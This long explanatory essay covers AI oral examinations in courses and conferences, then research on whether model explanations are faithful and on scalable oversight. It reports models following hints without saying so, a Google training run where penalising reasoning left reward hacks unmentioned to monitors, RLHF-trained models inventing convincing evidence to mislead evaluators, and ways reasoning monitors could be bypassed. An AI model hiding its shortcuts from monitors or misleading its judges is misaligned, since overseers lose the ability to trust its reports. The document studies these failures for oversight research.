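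A change in the teaching gave somewhat better evidence that the marks reflected what students had learned. Students in the first group averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, compared with 3.39 on framing a problem, and the instructors realised they had spent too little time on experiments. They gave the topic more time the next term, and the average rose to 2.70. The students were different and the examiner had also improved, so the extra teaching may not explain the whole rise.

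Grading cost $0.29 per examination in the first group and about $0.96 in the second, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the speech. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40 without spare minutes in a subscription. Two human graders at $25 an hour each would cost $25 for the same half hour.

The first version of the agent had serious faults. It asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and it interrupted students who paused to think by asking whether they were still there. It spoke in a professor's voice, cloned from a conference speech, and one student asked the researchers to "make it less mean". For the second group, the researchers chose a calmer voice and added a program to catch turns with more than one question, which cut the share of such turns to 11%. The interruptions continued even after the researchers tripled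 the silence the agent allowed to 15 seconds.

Thirty students answered a survey in the first group and 32 in the second, before they knew their grades:

| Students who said that | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| the examination tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| the questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| the examiner seemed fair | 33% | 56% |
| it was more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
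| they would prefer a written examination | 57% | 53% |
| they would prefer a human oral examiner | 27% | 19% |
| they would prefer an AI oral examiner | 13% | 25% |

Most students thought the examination tested their understanding, but about half would still have preferred a written one. Some of that half objected that adaptive questions were unfair because everyone should face the same difficulty. They have a point, since adapting the questions makes them hard to rehearse but also gives each student a different examination.

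### Asking students about their own work

The New York agent had only a summary of each project, whereas Sarne and colleagues' examiner read the work itself. They used it in spring 2026 in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where 247 students could use AI to write their programs but then had to explain them. Such a check was needed even before AI coding tools existed. Sarne and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their own code.

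Each examination had three questions and lasted up to 16 minutes. Students typed their answers on one side of the screen and could see their code on the other. The examiner, a language model, highlighted a line and asked about it, or asked what the program would do if something changed. It scored each answer from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the student had said what the code did but not why. A score of 4 or more made the next question harder, and a score of 2.5 or less made it easier.

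One student had written an empty function to receive signals, which are short messages that interrupt a program, and printed the results elsewhere. The examiner asked why the function did not print them itself. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that the usual printing command is unsafe while a program is handling a signal, and got a 3. The next answer got a 4. The student then got a 5 on a hard question about how the program kept its output in order whichever signals were waiting. The examiner needed more than one question to find both the gap in the student's knowledge and the stronger understanding elsewhere.

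A second model graded the transcript without seeing the full program, and a third graded the code's quality without seeing the transcript. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). Random oral scores would also be unrelated to code quality, but these correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree, so they reflected something about the students. That may partly be a general ability to write good answers, and Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the oral scores with human examiners' judgements.

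The system also assessed understanding separately from authorship. One student's code showed strong signs of AI writing, but the student explained a chain of six linked commands step by step and scored 92. Another student could not explain an instruction that ended a loop in the submitted program, denied having written that line, and scored 69. The system reported possible authorship problems to staff but did not count them in the grade. A marker's suspicion that an essay was bought should likewise only start an investigation.

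Model fees averaged at most $1.37 per examination. Students began sceptical and rated the format more favourably after a second examination.

Säljö's experiment suggests that expecting to be questioned makes only some students study more carefully. The Bar-Ilan course had a chance to test whether this expectation changes how students write programs. On the first two exercises, one lecture group expected an AI examination while the other expected automatic tests, and then they swapped. But nearly all the programs scored close to the maximum on the automatic tests, so the scores could not show whether students had written them differently.

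### When the examiner gives the answer away

A follow-up question can give away much of its answer. If the teacher had asked Tom whether the axis points the same way all year, he might have guessed from the wording that it does. Challen and Zilles tried to prevent this in typed examinations for a small course on AI at the University of Illinois. Students typed to one model while a second, hidden model had the rubric, tracked progress and suggested what to ask next. Students got full credit for a point only if they raised it themselves or after a general prompt such as "can you say more?"

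The hidden model did not apply this rule consistently. It gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model that later read the complete transcripts gave it to only two. When the hidden model reread the transcripts, it changed its grade about two-thirds of the time. Marking during the conversation therefore seems to have caused the leniency, probably because the model failed to keep track of which ideas had come from the questions. The two researchers agreed on the grade in only six of ten cases that they marked separately.

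To reproduce the fault, Challen and Zilles had a language model play a student who knew everything about the topic but offered only one fact per question. The live system gave this student the top grade. A rereading of the transcript gave "Needs Improvement", and they think the student deserved "Satisfactory" at best. Their rule protects against students who repeat what the examiner has just told them. But the simulated student did know the material, so the rule would also penalise a real student who is shy or answers only the question asked. It would be fairer to ask another question that requires the same idea but whose answer has not been revealed in the conversation.

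### A different kind of fluency

An oral examination takes away the advantage of polished prose, but it can reward people who speak quickly and confidently. One international student in New York said the difficulty was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English", not the material. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recognise that people who stutter, process information slowly or think in another language may do worse than they would on paper. They did not test whether the marks were equally accurate for different groups of students.

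Their figures are evidence against one crude form of this bias, in which students could raise their marks just by talking for longer, as BABEL could by adding paragraphs. Overall, the correlation between length and score was close to zero. In the first group, the shortest examination lasted nine minutes and earned the highest score, 19 out of 20, while the longest lasted 41 minutes and earned 12.

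The evidence on anxiety is mixed. Some students with arrangements for anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual examinations. All nine students who had taken an oral examination before found the AI examination more stressful than a written one, so unfamiliarity probably does not explain the high stress among the rest. But nine students is a small sample, and Challen and Zilles cite a large programming course in which stress fell after the first oral examination.

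Typing removes some of these disadvantages. At Bar-Ilan, students could revise an answer before sending it, choose between Hebrew and English, and get extra time if they were entitled to it. But typed answers are easier to copy from another AI, so an examiner has to supervise the room.

### Rehearsing for an oral examination

Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that rehearsal is harmless, because a student who has practised enough to answer any follow-up has learned the subject. This is right if the follow-ups are unpredictable, but an important part of their own first examination was predictable. The agent had instructions to choose at random from a list of eight business cases, but it chose the property company Zillow in six of the first seven examinations. After they removed that case, the agent chose predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. The examinations ran over nine days, so early candidates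 could easily have told their friends what to prepare.

They fixed this by having an ordinary program draw the case, after which no case came up more than 22% of the time. Knowing the case in advance does not tell a student what the follow-up questions will be, but a model that keeps choosing the same case may well repeat its follow-ups too. Examiners could check for this by comparing the questions across transcripts.

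Bar-Ilan's examiner drew on 20 to 43 topics per exercise, and students took the examination over several weeks, so students there could also pass topics on to each other. But each question was about the student's own program. A student who heard that the examiner often asked about error handling would still have to work out how that program handles errors, which is close to what the teacher wanted.

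Neither method stops a student from getting help during the examination. The New York students took it at home and had to film themselves, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that a fluent student could listen to a second AI through an earpiece and repeat its answers without anyone noticing.

### Researchers who must explain their papers

Research conferences now face a version of the coursework problem. For its June 2027 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) requires every paper to come with a 20–30 minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. The organisers fear that such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference, which exists partly so researchers can learn from one another. They also worry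 about the number of submissions, which was about 800 for each of the two previous meetings. The public list for 2027 on STOC's website has 1,665.

A recorded talk is the most predictable kind of oral examination. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* tell authors to cover the problem, its context, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and organise the talk, but an author must present it on camera. The instructions say the talk should reflect the author's own understanding, but a reviewer could not easily tell whether the author was reading a script written by a language model.

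In the video, the author chooses which steps to explain, and a viewer cannot ask where the proof would fail without one of its assumptions, or why a simpler method does not work. Such questions would separate an author who understands the proof from one who has memorised an account of it. The video may still do some good, because the effort of making one should discourage people from submitting papers they have barely read, and some authors will learn their own proof better by preparing to explain it. A clumsy or mistaken explanation can also alert a reviewer.

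Live questions might take less time than watching the videos. Watching every video, at 25 minutes each, would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Ten minutes of questions per paper would take about 280 hours, or just under three hours per member. The questioner would need to know the paper well, and the calls would be a nuisance to arrange, but the committee could limit them to papers it was inclined to accept. Reviewers currently do not have to watch the videos, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, which could hurt researchers who understand their work but present it badly.

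Hiring committees have fewer people to assess and can question them in person. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test more thoroughly than before how well the candidate understands them. The group suggests longer mathematical interviews or a "chalk talk", a talk at a blackboard that the audience can usually interrupt.

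Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already ask applicants for just three papers, and that German and Dutch funding agencies also judge researchers on a small selection. This limit gives committees time to read the papers, but doesn't ensure that they do. When Fortnow was a department chair, candidates had to upload a single paper, and Fortnow is not sure that someone always read it.

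Fortnow also suggests that an AI could interview candidates about their research and their part in it, but suspects that departments would feel uneasy about this. Voice AI has done well in ordinary recruitment. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite a field experiment with 70,000 applicants in which AI interviews raised job offers by 12% and staff retention by 16% to 18%. Those results are weak evidence of whether an AI can examine a researcher on a new theorem, because it would have to follow the proof well enough to notice which step the candidate had avoided.

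## Does a model's explanation describe how it reached its answer?

A language model can give a correct explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, as the boy did when he knew Australia's season from beach photographs but wrote out a derivation from Earth's tilt. Marking the explanation will not reveal this, because it may contain no mistakes. Researchers call such an explanation plausible, because people find it accurate and coherent, but not faithful.

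### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answers that 36 plus 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, the model describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add up the tens.

Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found a different method. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit. Together these are enough to find the answer, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and if the estimate is off by less than 5, the number ending in 5 that is closest to it is the correct total.

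Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. A teacher would give the explanation full marks. The model can also add, so this failing differs from being able to explain a concept but not apply it.

The researchers could test such findings by altering the model's internal activity. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, patterns of activity that correspond to Texas, called features, become active before it answers Austin. When the researchers replaced these with the features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model was therefore using the intermediate step, not just recalling a memorised answer.

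The researchers used the same tools to tell faithful from unfaithful working in harder calculations. For the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones, which included finding the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily calculate, the model described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. In one version, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, although the true value is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's working changed to arrive at the new one.

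Finding no trace of a calculation doesn't prove that none took place, because the tools for inspecting a model's internals capture only a fraction of what it computes. In 2025, using them on a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort. But anyone can test the model by changing the user's figure, which doesn't require access to the internals.

### Planting a hint

Researchers often use a version of that test on multiple-choice questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

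1. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an answer.
2. The researcher picks one of the other options at random, say B, and asks the question again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, the researcher checks whether its new reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is the share of these switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint. It needs a correction for chance, because models sometimes change their answers even without a hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20 of 100 questions and its reasoning mentions the professor in 8 of those 20, for a score of 40%. If asking the same questions twice without a hint would have moved 4 answers to that option, the hint caused only about 16 of the switches, and the corrected score is about 8 out of 16, or 50%.

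Models that reason at length before answering seem to do better on this test than those that don't. In an experiment reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), three such models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. The only hints used in that experiment were about what someone else believed, and the questions all came from one benchmark.

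Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models used six kinds of hint, including some that presented the answer as improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases, although the training did not penalise them for mentioning it.

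These rates are low, but an explanation that omits the hint isn't always false. Suppose Asha first answers that Australia has winter in December, hears that a professor disagrees, works through the effect of Earth's tilt again and changes her answer. If she then writes down only the argument from the tilt, she leaves out why she looked again but correctly describes what convinced her. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can likewise be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against relying on a search for words that refer to the hint, since a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning.

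A reader who wants to know whether an answer is independent of the professor needs to be told about the hint, whether or not the argument also contributed to the answer. To find out whether the argument contributed, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the written steps

According to *Lie to Me*, researchers in early experiments on Claude models cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then checked whether the final answer changed.

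A researcher asks a model how high the noon Sun is at 40° north in late June. The model writes that the Sun is at 50° in March, adds 23.5° for the Earth's tilt and gets 73.5°. The researcher then changes "adds" to "subtracts" and has the model continue from there. If it answers 26.5°, it is relying on the written steps. If it still answers 73.5°, it may have had the answer before writing them. The researcher can also cut the reasoning off after the first step. If the model can already give 73.5°, it did not need the rest. If rewording the steps without changing their meaning changes the answer, the model was relying on something in the wording that a reader would miss.

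An unchanged answer is ambiguous, since a careful model might correct the wrong sign without saying so. A changed answer is better evidence, but it shows only that the model uses what it has written. The model could still have left out something else that mattered. In the cosine problem, the false 0.8 may well have determined what the model wrote next, but the working never showed that it came from the user's figure.

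*Lie to Me* reports that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. A university that found a model's working reliable in algebra would therefore have to test it again on essays.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation was factually correct but misleading about the model, because a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and it said it was not.

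They call the property they measured counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads the explanation and predicts the model's answers to new, related questions, skipping any that the explanation does not settle. The main score is

precision = correct predictions / all predictions the observer makes

Suppose a model's answer is that Sydney is cooler in July than in January, and its explanation is that the southern half of Earth leans away from the Sun in July. The observer gets ten new questions. The explanation lets the observer predict the model's answers to eight of them, such as whether Cape Town is also cooler in July, but not to the other two, such as whether Sydney ever gets snow. If the model's answers match six of the eight predictions, precision is 75%.

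A second score, generality, increases with the variety of questions an explanation settles. Without it, an explanation could get perfect precision by settling only near-copies of the original question.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. The explanations' precision ranged from 77% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers expected explanations written before the answer to be more precise than those written afterwards, but found no clear difference.

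An observer might have nearly matched these scores without any explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who knew the right answers and assumed that the models did too would have predicted about 76% of their answers. This comparison is rough because the new questions may have been easier or harder.

In one check, the researchers made the models explain an answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that precision depends on the explanation's content, and that a bad explanation makes predictions worse than guessing. It doesn't show that an ordinary explanation makes predictions better than having none. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes that comparison. Its predictor is given the question, the model's answer and the new question, and makes a prediction. It then predicts again with the explanation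 added, and any improvement is due to the explanation.

Such a comparison is even more important for a second task in the 2023 study, choosing the reply that people would prefer. Precision on this task was 85% to 93%, but GPT-4 was the observer. When it predicted which reply GPT-4 had chosen, it could have done well by following its own preferences.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. These ratings correlated with one another at 0.39 but had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make them more informative about the models.

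That conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Each explanation settled only about 59% of its ten new questions on average. With six questions and a true precision of 80%, chance alone would typically move the measured precision by 16 points, which would hide a modest correlation. The agreement of 0.39 between raters shows that the plausibility ratings were not just noise, but it doesn't measure noise in the precision scores.

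Even perfect precision would not prove that an explanation is faithful. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, even if Claude uses another method. Its mistakes would be more informative, because forgetting to carry turns 95 into 85, whereas an estimate that is too high could produce 105. Conversely, a complete list of a model's parameters would be faithful but useless to a human, which is why Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness and simulatability as separate properties.

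### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Researchers who study a model's internals also score explanations by how well they predict. A large model has too many features for people to describe by hand, so a second language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about fishing". A language model then receives the description and marked words from other passages, and judges which marks correctly show where the feature was active. The more accurate its judgments are, the higher the description scores.

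Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on trained language models and on versions that had learned nothing because their parameters were replaced with random numbers. They used the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A program called a sparse autoencoder extracted features from both versions, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each layer they examined.

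In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, as an earlier study of one-layer models had found. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The descriptions of the random networks could still be accurate. A random network responds differently to different words, so one of its features may be active only on the word "the", and a description that says so is correct. The features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every layer. Those of the trained model became less tied to specific words in later layers, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score isn't evidence that the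 method has found something the model learned. They do not claim that the method finds nothing in trained models.

Any score for explanations needs a control, a case in which there is nothing worth explaining. If a description of a random network scores 0.8, a developer learns very little from a score of 0.8 for a trained one. BABEL's nonsense essays were the control for an essay grader. When observers use explanations to predict a model's answers, the control is an observer who sees no explanation, or sees an explanation for a different question.

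### Training models to report their own computations

If models describe carrying because people do, developers could try training them on better examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their own features represent, how changes to their internal activity affect the output, and which words in a prompt influenced the answer. The correct answers came from interpretability experiments. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of this kind. A model was generally better at describing its own computations than another model was, even a more capable one.

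This is evidence that models can use some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But the reports can only be as good as the answer key. If the key consists of high-scoring feature descriptions, and descriptions of features in random networks can score similarly, a model may learn to accurately report trivial facts about itself.

Chen and colleagues also suggest rewarding a model when an observer correctly predicts its answers from its explanation. In the Casablanca example, the model could earn this reward by giving a better reason for its answer about the sandwich, or by keeping the same reason and starting to say that pork belly is hard to find. Either change would make the explanation a better guide to the model's behaviour. The second would also make its answers less accurate if pork belly is easy to find, so developers would have to check accuracy as well.

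### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

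During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the total also grew by 26%. Silent hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. The model's use of hacking-related words therefore fell much faster than its admissions did, perhaps because it discussed its hacks more briefly or in other words. These totals are only illustrative, because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not the number of hacks.

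Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The passage Cheng quotes compares the runs only on mentions, so the rise in hacking itself could have happened without the penalty, as it often does when a model trains for a long time on tasks with a loophole.

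A hypothetical coding task shows why penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning affects what the model writes more than how it acts. The model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 0.3 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut passes 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Average points from tests | Penalty | Average reward |
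|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Training makes the third behaviour more likely. A penalty of 0.6 for mentioning the shortcut would make an attempt that mentions it earn less than an honest attempt, but an attempt that uses it silently would still earn the most. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whichever attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning. A grader could instead inspect the program and apply the 0.6 penalty for using the shortcut, which would cut the reward to 0.3 whether or not the reasoning mentioned it.

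Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is compatible with Mang and colleagues' success in rewarding sound steps in mathematics, because a grader can check from the page whether one line of algebra follows from another, but cannot tell what a model has left out. Rewarding sound steps also guarantees only that the written argument is sound. A model could still remember the answer and add a valid proof, as the boy with the photographs did.

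### Can unfaithful reasoning still be useful?

Researchers who monitor models for misbehaviour reply that they only need a model's reasoning to contain a warning when something is wrong, not to give a complete and accurate account of how it reached its answer. A warning is more likely when the model cannot do the task without writing things down. A model can follow a professor's hint without mentioning it, so hint tests are a poor guide to harder tasks. A model that cannot multiply two six-digit numbers internally has to write out intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Similarly, if a model needed to plan a long series of steps to sabotage a program, parts of the plan would probably appear in its reasoning, even if it gave a false reason for them.

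Google's figures partly support this. At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned 63.6% of the hacks. If each hack independently had that chance of being mentioned, at least one of any five would appear in the reasoning more than 99% of the time, which would be enough to alert a developer that the model was hacking. But hacks of the same kind might all have gone unmentioned, and a monitor that had to stop every hack would have missed over a third of them.

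A model can also be faithful in what it writes and still be hard to monitor. *Lie to Me* describes research in which some models appeared faithful but left key factors out of their reasoning. Some model families were much easier to monitor than others.

The argument from necessity also depends on how well a model can control what it writes. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, and that nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. A model that can keep a subject out of its reasoning on request might be able to do so in other circumstances, though the ability is not evidence that it does.

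Newer designs may also reduce how much of its reasoning a model has to write down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Models with recurrent depth generally pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next word. The more a model can work out this way, the fewer tasks will require it to write out intermediate steps that a monitor can read.

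## Can weaker overseers judge the explanations of stronger models?

Tom's teacher already knew whether Earth's axis moves between June and December, so recognised the wrong answer at once. Someone overseeing a more capable model often doesn't know the answer and can't work it out in the time available, so much of their evidence is the model's own explanation.

Training a model on an overseer's judgments can make those judgments less reliable as evidence. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, one with an explanation that contradicts itself and one with an explanation that goes wrong in a step the overseer can't follow. The overseer rejects the first and approves the second, so training makes explanations like the second more common. As a result, a growing share of the model's remaining wrong answers are ones this overseer can't catch.

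### Rewarding approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first direct evidence of this from human evaluators. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer uses those predictions to train the original model.

In one task, the policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They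 could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers tried two reward models for the passage questions. One imitated human judgments of similar arguments, and the other was trained on website users' comparisons of two models' replies. For programs, they used a simpler signal, rewarding the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 easy tests per program.

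| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before training. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

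Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited invented evidence that plainly didn't fit. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence included convincing statistics. The model's programs also became harder to read and avoided the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could easily find the mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

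Wen and colleagues also trained models for correctness, using the known answers. These models answered correctly more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. On the passages, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the models had not been trained to write explanations that would convince them.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. The policy received so little of the passage that it was not enough to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases.

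They retrained a policy in one of the three settings, general preferences, using the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They blame the hacking entirely on the missing text, but when they cut the text again and kept the newer model, the hacking did not return, even though accuracy was near chance. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned nothing useful, but some other change, such as the newer model, must help explain why it stopped hacking.

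A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a fair defence of using a judge that cannot check the source, since that is the central problem of scalable oversight. But it does little to justify hiding the source from the policy, which then has no honest way to earn its reward.

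The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and they would be somewhat surprised if the smaller flaws they found in the programming task explained most of the effect on that task. So the experiment still shows that a model trained against a judge who can't check its answers will learn to fool people who can check them a little, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces this behavior.

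### Debate in front of human judges

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, a weaker judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so honest arguments would win. The equivalent in a school would be a second marker whose job is to find fault with the first marker's verdict.

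Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. By 2024 the results were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, but not as a consultant trained to persuade. Other experiments had found that debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

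Human judges have done better in recent studies than in earlier ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9% more accurate about claims concerning COVID-19, while consultancy made them slightly less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

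The gain within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so part of its rise may be a return toward the average. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point difference in final scores could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave some people what was in effect a transfer task. After the debate, these people judged a different claim about the same topic, and 58.4% were right. The researchers read this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the figure is close to the 57.6% above. But 58.4% is also statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the judges may have learned who won the argument without learning much about the topic.

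Voting gave the best results. When several people read the same debate and voted, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks help a debater win. They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a trick such as professional jargon, a logical fallacy or length. Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. If only the side accusing the innocent suspect used them, a judge who would otherwise be right 58% of the time would be right about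 49% of the time.

Liu and colleagues kept only those debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six model judges. This probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, but training also reinforces whatever tactics work. They report that speaking order had an even larger effect, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That result is less reliable because the same side always opened in each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side opened may have been easier.

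Only 30% of the judges worked out which side had used a trick, and they were less likely than the others to believe that side (48% against 63%). Judges who explained their verdict with physical evidence rather than motive or opportunity were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better judges may look for physical evidence anyway, but telling judges to look for it would be easy to try.

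### Is debate better than simply asking?

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it useless to a judge who trusts it. In ordinary use, a strong model gives its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people helped by a capable model, in which none of the extra procedures gave them an overall advantage. Its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than by simply consulting a leading modern model that was free to choose its answer.

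Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. An overseer who believes every answer will be right 90 times. An overseer who judges debates and picks the truthful side 58% of the time would reject about 6 of the 10 wrong answers, but also about 38 of the 90 right ones. Debate at that level of accuracy would leave the overseer with less accurate beliefs than trusting the model would. It could still be useful in training, where a reward that slightly favors truthful answers has a cumulative effect over many thousands of them. It could also help when the overseer has a particular reason to doubt the model.

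### One critique and a judge who checks it

A simpler procedure is to have another model criticise the answer once. Researchers showed in 2022 and 2024 that written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics also invent flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model to judge. One model solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, so neither model has to defend an answer it has not chosen. In the comparison, the first model defends its solution and there is no critic.

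| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
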